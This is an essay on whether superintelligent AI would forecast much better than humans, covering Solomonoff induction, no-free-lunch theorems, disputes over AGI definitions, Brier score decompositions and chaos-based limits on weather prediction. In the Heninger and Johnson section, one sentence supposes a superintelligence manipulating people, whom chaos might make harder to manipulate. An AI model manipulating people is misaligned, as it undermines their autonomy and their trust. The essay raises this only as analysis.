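That ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and which AIXI uses to anticipate what will happen. It works as follows:

1. Take every hypothesis that a program can express, where a hypothesis assigns probabilities to whatever comes next.
2. Give each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−K).
3. After each observation, multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened.
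4. Forecast with the weighted average of all the hypotheses.

A simple example has only two hypotheses, with equal starting weights: it always rains, or each day is a fair coin toss. After five wet days, the first has 32 times the weight of the second, and the forecast for the sixth day is a 98.5% chance of rain. If the sixth day is dry, the weight of "always rains" drops to zero and the forecast for the seventh falls to 50%. The full method does this with infinitely many hypotheses.

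Solomonoff proved a limit on the errors in 1978. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the limit in words, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives its size. For yes-or-no events,

Σ E(ξₜ − μₜ)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

Here μₜ is the true probability of event t given everything that came before, ξₜ is Solomonoff's forecast of it, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. The sum covers infinitely many events but its total is finite, so the gap between the forecasts and the true probabilities must shrink toward zero.

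The squared gap is also the first term of the expected Brier score, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the bound limits how much worse than a perfect forecaster Solomonoff's method can do. If a program for the true probabilities takes 1,000 bits, the total excess is at most 693, which over a million forecasts averages less than 0.0007 each. Over the first 1,000 forecasts, however, the bound averages 0.69 each, which is too loose to be useful, since someone who always says 50% never exceeds the perfect forecaster's expected score by more than 0.25. The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so a forecaster could do almost perfectly on ordinary days and make most of its mistakes in the few weeks before a war.

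The forecasts of Solomonoff's method converge to the true probabilities, not to the outcomes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the example of a weather forecaster, whose announced chance of rain should come close to the true chance. If the true chance is 30% every day, the method's forecasts approach 30%, but they never show which days will be wet. For a fair coin, the forecasts settle on 50% with a Brier score of 0.25, because the irreducible uncertainty, p(1 − p), remains however many times the coin is tossed.

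In a deterministic universe, every true probability is 0 or 1, so the forecasts would converge to the outcomes, and the number of wrong predictions would have a limit proportional to K. But a program that reproduced every storm and election would need the exact starting state of the universe or something equivalent. It would be so long that the limit would be meaningless for any number of forecasts we could ever make.

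### Why nobody can run it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal that no computer can carry out. To find K, we would have to know which of the shorter programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever, and no general method can determine that. We can compute estimates of the weighted average that rise toward the correct value, but we never know how far below it they are.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no forecaster we can program learns every computable pattern. For any such forecaster, a second program can run it every day and make happen whatever it considered less likely. The forecaster is then wrong every day, although the events follow a definite rule that some other program could predict. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes from a generalized version of this argument that Solomonoff's attempt at a universal method fails, and that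 in this sense there is no universal prior.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run. Approximations therefore lack the guarantee that makes the choice of machine harmless, and nobody can use the original because it is not computable. Powerful computable predictors exist, but Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that they must be highly complex, and that past a moderate level of complexity Gödel's incompleteness theorem obstructs their analysis. A superintelligent forecaster might therefore predict very well even though nobody could prove how well.

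Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about the connection with real systems. Developers train language models to give high probability to the next piece of text, which can be seen as roughly approximating Solomonoff's method with limited computing power. Genewein and colleagues think this supports the view that current methods could go quite far, but they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

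### The no-free-lunch theorems

No system could be better than all others at every possible problem. David Wolpert proved this for learning from data, and he and William Macready proved it for optimization. Their results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) summarizes them as showing that no algorithm outperforms any other when we average uniformly over all possible problems of a given type. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that no program for sorting cases into categories does better on average than random guessing. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that memorized answers don't count, because the theorems apply to performance on cases the algorithm hasn't seen.

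Suppose it has rained for three days and we want to forecast the fourth. Of the 16 possible four-day records of wet and dry days, two begin with three wet days, and one of those ends wet and the other dry. If all 16 are equally likely, the chance of rain on the fourth day is one half, as it would be after any other three days. Any forecaster, however capable, would therefore be right half the time, including AIXI.

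The theorems depend on this assumption of equal likelihood, which *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) examines critically. In the example, it means that each day's weather is an independent toss of a fair coin, so the past carries no information about the future and nobody expects superintelligence to help. In reality, wet days tend to follow wet days, and forecasters who use this do better than those who don't. Legg and Hutter also reject the assumption, since their measure doesn't weight environments equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that there is a free lunch if simpler problems are more likely, although the algorithms that achieve it are computable only in the limit.

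The reply holds only if the world has the kind of structure the learner expects. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. Their concern is missing data. US election polls often have response rates below 2%. If 2% of people respond and 52% of them support a candidate, support in the whole population could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%, unless we assume something about the people who didn't answer. Polling more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow that range. Only different data or a further assumption can, and Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will handle this problem better than people do.

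Sterkenburg argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. A system with good assumptions could still beat us at nearly every problem we care about, since those are a tiny and atypical part of all possible problems. The theorems therefore leave superintelligence possible, but they mean that "general" intelligence alone can't guarantee better forecasts in any particular field.

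### Chollet's definition and rare events

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience and the tasks' generalization difficulty (roughly, how far they are from anything it has practiced). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make even an inefficient learner skilled.

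Chollet's definition partly overlaps with Legg and Hutter's, which also favors efficient use of data, because an agent that learns from fewer observations starts earning rewards sooner. They leave out efficiency in computing power, on the grounds that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls Chollet's definition a descendant of theirs and considers both highly subjective. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we mean by the word.

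Under this definition, forecasting well from plentiful data is weak evidence of intelligence. A program trained on decades of hourly weather records may forecast tomorrow's rain very well but forecast once-a-century floods very poorly. An efficient learner should have its greatest advantage over an inefficient one in forecasting rare events, because they offer few examples to learn from.

Flood forecasting illustrates how large that advantage could be. Suppose a port has had no major flood in thirty years. That would happen about 55% of the time if floods come once in 50 years on average, and 97% of the time if they come once in 1,000 years. The record therefore favors the lower rate by less than 2 to 1, and no amount of intelligence can get more evidence from those thirty observations. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible rate as equally plausible at the start, gives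 a 1 in 32 chance of a flood next year, about thirty times too high if the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

A better estimate has to come from other knowledge, such as records from similar ports, the physics of storm surges or traces of old floods in the mud. Generality could help here, because a system that knew all these fields might see connections that a specialist in one of them would miss. But some events have no useful precedent anywhere. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which the questioner gives the player $10 for each of the first twelve "yes" answers, then shoots the player after the thirteenth. They still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because nothing in the first twelve rounds suggested otherwise.

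Chollet's approach also suggests a way to test forecasters. We could give two systems the same background knowledge and the same short record from a field new to both, then compare how accurately they predict what happens next. Testing them on rare events would require a great many fields, because most short records would contain no such events.

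## Objections to the idea of being better at everything

The definitions above assume that one mind can be better than another at solving problems in general. Critics have raised several objections to this assumption. Some of these fail as objections to the idea of superintelligence but still give reason to doubt that a superintelligence would forecast much better.

### No single scale for minds

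Calling a machine more intelligent than a person seems to require a scale that can rank both. But minds have many abilities, and nobody has found a non-arbitrary way to combine them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, scores a system on all of them and combines the results. One such model might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. They don't think using humans as the standard helps. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and people can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

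The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts a public quarrel in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people only seem general to themselves, and are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough of the possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but he considers the brain an approximate Turing machine, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

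Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. I think LeCun's side has the stronger argument on forecasting, because the condition of "enough data" is often not met. A forecaster with ample time and memory still has only a limited number of past coups to learn from.

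Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists outperform generalists when resources are limited. They expect that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry won't fold proteins as well as one that does only that. If they are right, the best forecaster might be a system built for forecasting rather than a superintelligence. But a general system with far more computing power than the specialist could still outperform it, and they acknowledge that a general system might develop specialized parts of its own.

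If a machine is better than people at every task, we can call it better overall without a single scale, which answers the whole objection. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics, 85 in law and 72 in forecasting, while the best people score 60, 80 and 70. The machine comes out ahead whatever weights we choose. If its forecasting score drops to 66, it still leads by 82 to 70 with equal weights, but the people lead if forecasting counts for more than five-sixths of the total and the other two subjects share the rest equally. So defining superintelligence as being better at "virtually all" tasks brings back the problem of weights, but only for someone who cares far more about the exceptions than about everything else, as a person who wants a forecaster might.

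The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, thinks critics make too much of the hard cases. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows a 2017 parody that uses the critics' reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on how we measure, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

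The idea of superintelligence makes sense, but that doesn't make a superintelligent machine likely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay uneven in its abilities as long as its architecture differs from ours. They consider a system that beats us at virtually everything much less likely than one with some superhuman skills and some serious gaps. They also warn against generalizing from one kind of test. A high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in humans, but that correlation needn't hold for machines.

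Some evidence supports the idea of being better at everything. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* ranks AI models on one scale that combines many benchmarks, with GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro at about 162 in April 2026. A single score is a useful summary if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, but it is much weaker evidence about a skill that the benchmarks don't cover.

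### People with tools

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI with people working without it. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In a sense, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we should ask about power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with it, since people can use AI as another tool.

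Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines can far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks, mostly those that need great speed. In a slide deck on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor count geopolitical forecasting among the tasks that trained people already do nearly as well as possible.

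People with the same AI can always copy its answer, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, the human in a human-AI team can hardly do better than that. If forecasting went the same way, AI would still be no better than people with AI, but the people would add nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power is more useful, because power can sometimes replace foresight. A central bank predicts its own next interest rate better than a more intelligent outsider can, because it sets the rate. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this distinction to safety, accepting that AI capabilities will probably keep growing but wanting to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

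Like Sotala, the AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason to think humans have reached it. It doubts that there is a "human level" at all. The best performer in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world, and better tools raise the record further. Assuming that the current leader can't be beaten would be like seeing the fastest human run 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. Still, the project grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may be little room for improvement in it.

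I think this is right about limits, but a long series of broken records can add up to a small improvement. The men's 100-meter record fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009, an improvement of about 10%. Forecasters keep getting better, but we can't tell from that whether the remaining improvements will be large or small.

A related argument is that a superintelligence would be only an ordinary mind with better equipment. People who expect superintelligence usually point out that chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, that computers can have far more memory, and that copies of a program can share what they learn. These advantages, the argument goes, would not give a machine a new kind of thought.

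Definitions of superintelligence measure performance, regardless of how it is achieved. Chess programs have become much stronger without a new kind of thought. *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the rating of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, at about 2850, close to the 2837 of the best human player, and the best programs now at 3700. By the standard rating formula, Deep Blue would score less than one point in 100 games against them. Today's programs still search through possible moves, but with better hardware and better ways of judging positions.

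Some people who make the equipment argument add that an answer nobody could ever explain to a human wouldn't be intelligent. Forecasts seem to be a counterexample, because we can score them without understanding the reasoning behind them. If a machine's unexplained probabilities were more accurate than ours over a thousand questions, we would have good reason to use them.

The argument is still a reason to expect a smaller advantage, since extra speed and memory add little once a forecaster has read everything relevant. People with the same equipment would also get part of the benefit, as meteorologists did when they began using computers.

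### Who chooses the domains

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" leaves open whose interests count, so whether a machine qualifies as superintelligent can depend on who chooses the domains.

This has already happened with AGI. In March, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered AGI achieved, while recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure it. In September, Huang announced that AGI had arrived, this time with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester also criticizes Marcus for turning to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence, after he had helped write a definition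 of AGI.

A model's score on a fixed test can still depend on the choice of testing software. Supporters of the September claim relied on a benchmark run by ARC Prize. According to The Next Web (2026), Astra scored 99.9% on this benchmark in OpenAI's own testing software and 62.7% in different software.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, is a serious attempt to settle the list of abilities. It requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that draws on more than a century of research on ability tests. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored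 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Forecasting isn't on the list. The nearest entries are probability, under mathematics, and induction and planning, under reasoning. A system could score 100% without ever having forecast a real event. The paper also defines superintelligence, but in terms of Bostrom's "domains of interest", which it doesn't list.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory storage would still earn nine points for its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes only how to combine them:

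| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over a range of methods | 7% | 24% |

The lower rows give weak abilities more weight than the ordinary average does, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. The 16% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%.

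*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking the abilities they test from a theory they can't revise to suit a result. But it notes that they still choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight and combine the scores.

Other definitions are meant to capture what matters without a long list. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at any human task, and also learn other tasks that have "utility", but they don't define that word. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reports that Altman has suggested a superintelligence is a system that could do better than any person as US president or as head of a major company or very large laboratory. This would include forecasting indirectly, since a president has to judge what other governments will do. But we can't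 run the same presidency twice to compare the system's performance with a person's.

The obvious remedy is to agree on the list of tasks, the tests and the weights before anyone sees the results. The vagueness would also matter little if a machine were far ahead on every proposed list. We can include forecasting on the list, but inferring better forecasting from general superiority then raises a different problem.

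### Better forecasting by definition

A superintelligence defined as better than us at forecasting, as Good's machine is, would forecast better simply by definition. We can't infer from the definition how much better it would forecast, or whether such a machine can exist. If the definition doesn't cover forecasting, it gives us no reason to expect better forecasts.

Let H be the expected Brier score of the best human forecasters on some set of questions, M the machine's, and L the lowest expected score any forecaster could achieve with the information obtainable at the time. The machine's lead is H − M, which can't exceed the headroom, H − L. Let d be the smallest lead we would call large.

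| What the definition requires in forecasting | Gain it guarantees | Headroom that makes it impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A large lead, as in Good's definition | At least d | Less than d |
| Any lead, as at Level 5 of Morris and colleagues | Above zero, but perhaps tiny | Zero |
| A large lead or optimal forecasts, as in Arbital's definition | d or the whole headroom, whichever is smaller | None |
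| Nothing, if "virtually all" leaves forecasting out | None, and the machine may be worse | None |

Suppose the best humans score 0.12 and we call a lead of 0.02 large. If the lowest possible score is 0.06, a superintelligence under Good's definition or Arbital's must score 0.10 or lower. If the lowest possible score is 0.11, no system can meet Good's definition, while Arbital's requires a score of 0.11, only 0.01 better than the best humans. If the humans are already at the limit, a superintelligence in Arbital's sense forecasts exactly as well as they do. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* describes the same result for tic-tac-toe, where optimal play isn't superhuman.

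Arguments that superintelligence is possible don't show how large the gain would be either. AI Impacts (2022) notes that the whole human population, as one system, can already do any task as well as the person who does it best. This shows that such a system is physically possible, but in the notation above it gives M = H, again a gain of zero. AI Impacts also argues that we know of no reason to think human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence, but grants that they seem to be near the limit on some specific tasks.

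Defenders of the inference can answer that they never relied on the definition alone. Forecasting draws on reading, memory, reasoning and knowledge of many fields, and a machine far ahead of us in all of these would probably forecast better too. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that abilities are correlated in machines, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn us not to infer from the human case. It also leaves open how much better the machine would forecast, which Sotala treats as a separate question and tries to answer from research on human expertise.

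The AI Futures Project gives a reason, independent of definitions, to expect that forecasting can improve beyond human level. Evolution put no particular pressure on humans to forecast as accurately as possible, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit. This argument has some force, but evolution didn't select humans for tic-tac-toe either, and they reach the limit there because the game is easy. People could be near the limit in forecasting for the opposite reason, if the available information is such a weak guide to what will happen that nobody could do much better.

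## How much of the future can be predicted at all

Forecasts go wrong for three reasons. The forecaster may reason badly, lack evidence that somebody could have obtained, or face uncertainty that no obtainable evidence would remove. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave nearly the same list for imperfect weather forecasts in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (1965): inadequate methods, insufficient observations, or an atmosphere whose past and present don't fully determine its future. He doubted that the last cause explained much of the failure of forecasts in his day.

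More intelligence directly reduces only the errors caused by bad reasoning. A better reasoner learns more from the same articles, or stops saying 90% when 70% is right. But if the river above a town has no gauge, thinking harder won't reveal the water level. Intelligence can help decide where to put a gauge or design a cheaper one, but someone still has to install it and wait for readings. New instruments can also reduce uncertainty that was irreducible in earlier forecasts. Lorenz wrote that entire hurricanes could go unnoticed over parts of the ocean, but satellites can now detect them.

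The earlier formula for the expected Brier score had a single term for the forecaster's own error, (q − p)², which we can now split in two. If r is the best probability that anyone could give with the forecaster's own evidence, the expected score is the average of

(q − r)² + (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

where the terms measure bad reasoning, missing evidence and irreducible uncertainty, in that order.

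Suppose half of all events have a true chance of 0.3 and half have a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who knows every chance exactly gets an average Brier score of 0.21, all of it irreducible. A second forecaster, who can't tell the two kinds of event apart, does best by always saying 0.5 and scores 0.25, with the extra 0.04 due to missing evidence. A third can tell them apart but exaggerates, saying 0.1 and 0.9, and also scores 0.25, with the extra 0.04 due to bad reasoning. Clearer thinking would help the third forecaster immediately, but the second needs more data.

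On 30% of the questions, even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event scores worse than someone who always says 0.5. It takes about 80 independent questions for the expected gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error.

Good reasoning can apparently make up for a lot of missing evidence. Sotala relays a claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than US intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secrets. The claim comes from an unnamed participant who spoke to a newspaper columnist. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it, but Tetlock believes it.

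### Murphy's decomposition

With real events we don't know r or p, so we can't calculate those three terms from a forecaster's record. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found another way to split the Brier score in 1973, which needs only the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

We calculate it by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability and finding how often the events in each group happened.

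- Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened. It measures calibration, and despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often a group's events happened and the base rate for all the events.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is that base rate.

The averages count each group in proportion to its size. In the example above, half of the events happen overall, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for everyone:

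| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every chance, says 0.3 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerates, says 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Murphy's uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, and an oracle with perfect resolution would cancel all of it, so it doesn't measure irreducible uncertainty. The irreducible part is what remains after subtracting the highest resolution anyone could achieve. In this example it is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, which we know only because we chose the true chances ourselves. If a real forecaster has a resolution of 0.04, we can't tell from the record whether 0.05 or 0.20 was possible.

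Poor reliability is comparatively easy to fix. Once we notice that someone's 0.9 forecasts come true 70% of the time, we can read them as 0.7. So to forecast much better than well-calibrated people, a superintelligence would need to improve almost entirely through better resolution. It would have to tell apart cases that look the same to us, which is possible only if obtainable information distinguishes them.

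### From Laplace to Lorenz

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could calculate the whole future from them. AI Impacts quotes his remark that astronomy offers "a feeble idea of this intelligence". This is the classic reason to think that forecasts can always be improved. If the future can be calculated this way, better measurement and calculation should keep producing better forecasts.

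Nobody can measure the present exactly, though. Until the 19th century, physicists tacitly assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future (*Chaos at fifty*, Physics Today). This works well for planets, but Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that it can fail even in a very simple system of three equations for a fluid heated from below. The equations determine the future completely, but two slightly different starting states can develop into considerably different ones, a sensitivity that is the core of what we now call chaos.

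People usually call sensitivity to initial conditions the butterfly effect, after a 1972 talk by Lorenz whose title asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) notes that the session's organizer, Philip Merilees, supplied the title while Lorenz was abroad. Lorenz himself had used a sea gull as the metaphor.

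In a simple chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formula for how long a forecast lasts,

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀),

where δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error we can tolerate and λ is the growth rate. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times better buys about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is 20 more days of forecast. Another thousandfold improvement buys another 20. To see a whole year further ahead, we would have to improve the measurements by a factor of about 10⁵⁵. The formula makes long forecasts absurdly expensive, but it sets no final limit.

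Lorenz pointed out in 1965 that we can predict tides about as accurately several years ahead as several days ahead, because they are essentially periodic. Weather is mostly not periodic, and how far ahead we can predict it varies. In his 28-variable model, errors as large as those of real instruments took from a few days to a few weeks to become intolerable, depending on the circulation pattern at the start.

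### When smaller errors grow faster

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that weather is much less predictable than the formula implies. He considered fluids with motion on many scales, from storm systems down to clouds and small eddies, and argued that some of these fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two random ones within a fixed time limit, however small the initial difference.

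Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system double roughly every three days, errors in its clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the errors that remain are smaller and may grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. The total is

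7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days,

however many times we halve the boxes.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, looked for this pattern in a US weather model, using points they read off another team's published graph of wind forecast errors. The growth rate rose steeply as the errors shrank. Their fit gives a horizon of (1 − E₀^0.63)/0.063 days, where E₀ is the initial error as a share of the largest possible error. The horizon is the time at which the forecast has lost all resemblance to the actual weather, so forecasts stop being useful sooner than that.

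| Initial error, as a share of the maximum | Horizon if errors always double every two days | Horizon with Brisch and Kantz's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 days | 12 days |
| 1% | 13 days | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 20 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.0001% | 40 days | 15.9 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

The evidence for a finite limit is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of days. Brisch and Kantz list earlier estimates ranging from 7 to 15 days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate. Palmer acknowledges that mathematicians haven't derived the limit from the Navier-Stokes equations. The 2026 proof about a forced version of those equations concerns the related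 question of whether solutions break down, but it doesn't settle whether the limit follows from the equations.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were at the largest scales. They suggest that these errors, rather than tiny ones, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather features. This is relatively good news, because better observations can reduce large-scale errors most easily.

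The sum does not go on forever, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. Below that scale the ordinary exponential formula applies again, so a forecaster could in principle gain more time by reducing the initial errors. For a wind of 10 meters per second and eddies a kilometer across, a formula from Valadão and colleagues implies that gaining less than two minutes would require initial errors smaller by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. Long before that point, the random motion of the air's molecules swamps any further precision.

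### Heninger and Johnson's argument

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the AI Impacts essay. They define superintelligence generously, as a system with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as we like, limited only by physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one. Their argument runs as follows:

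1. No one can know the starting state of a system exactly. Every instrument has finite precision, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.
2. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows until it affects events that we can see.
3. After that, no one can reliably predict the details, because the necessary information was never available.
4. Chaotic systems therefore offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

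The argument is convincing for systems known to be chaotic, such as the atmosphere, but much less secure for politics and markets. Heninger and Johnson try to extend it to people by noting that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which might also make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Even if it is, the unpredictable choices of millions of shoppers may largely cancel out in a forecast of total sales, though those of six officers planning a coup probably won't.

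### Room below the limit

One reader objected in a comment that the essay conflates whether a superintelligence would be omniscient with whether intelligence can go far beyond the human level. The reader imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed. The reader argued that this AI still couldn't predict the weather a year ahead, but would obviously outperform humans at a great many things.

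Sotala also holds that the existence of limits on prediction doesn't mean humans are near them, and he tries to show that large gains are possible. His main evidence comes from Tetlock's tournament. On the 0-to-1 scale, which halves the scores he reports, superforecasters finished the first year at 0.125 and the other participants at 0.185. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that a moderate improvement in reasoning can let a forecaster predict much further ahead, without the exponential increase in effort that arguments from chaos suggest.

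He expects AI to improve on superforecasters in several ways. People's mental simulations typically handle about three causes and six steps, while computer models can already handle thousands of variables. An AI could also write its model down explicitly and correct it after each mistake. It could investigate many parts of a question at once and combine the results internally, whereas each member of a human team has to read much of the same material. Fine distinctions between probabilities also help, since superforecasters' accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%.

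This is good evidence that most volunteers were far from the limit, but it doesn't show how far the superforecasters were from it. Sotala reports that their score had fallen to 0.035 by the end of the second year. On questions like those, even a perfect forecaster could improve on them by only 0.035, which is less than their first-year lead over the other participants. But scores depend heavily on the questions. The ForecastBench figure for a typical superforecaster corresponds to about 0.097, which leaves more room for improvement, though estimates of how much is achievable vary. Sotala says the size of an AI's advantage is unclear.

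Sotala also argues that the limit on what can be predicted depends on who is forecasting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern theory made it a field in which skill counts. An AI might likewise find reliable signs of events that people now consider unpredictable, though some surprises may have no such signs. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee attacks like those of September 11, 2001, but Sotala thinks that once such an event has happened, an AI could predict its consequences better than anyone else.

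### Predicting odds instead of events

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system may stay predictable after its details have become unpredictable. For example, we can say roughly how many days it will rain next March, even though nobody can say which days.

Some large, slow patterns also remain predictable well beyond two weeks. The European weather center ECMWF reports that its 2013 system had skill in predicting the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of rain and wind that travels around the tropics, up to about 27 days ahead. That range had grown by about a day per year since 2004. The center can also predict monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño months in advance.

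Forecasters can estimate in advance how predictable the weather will be by running an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and seeing how far the results spread. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) concludes that the extreme sensitivity Lorenz described in 1969 is intermittent in the real atmosphere, and that forecasters can use ensembles to predict when it will occur.

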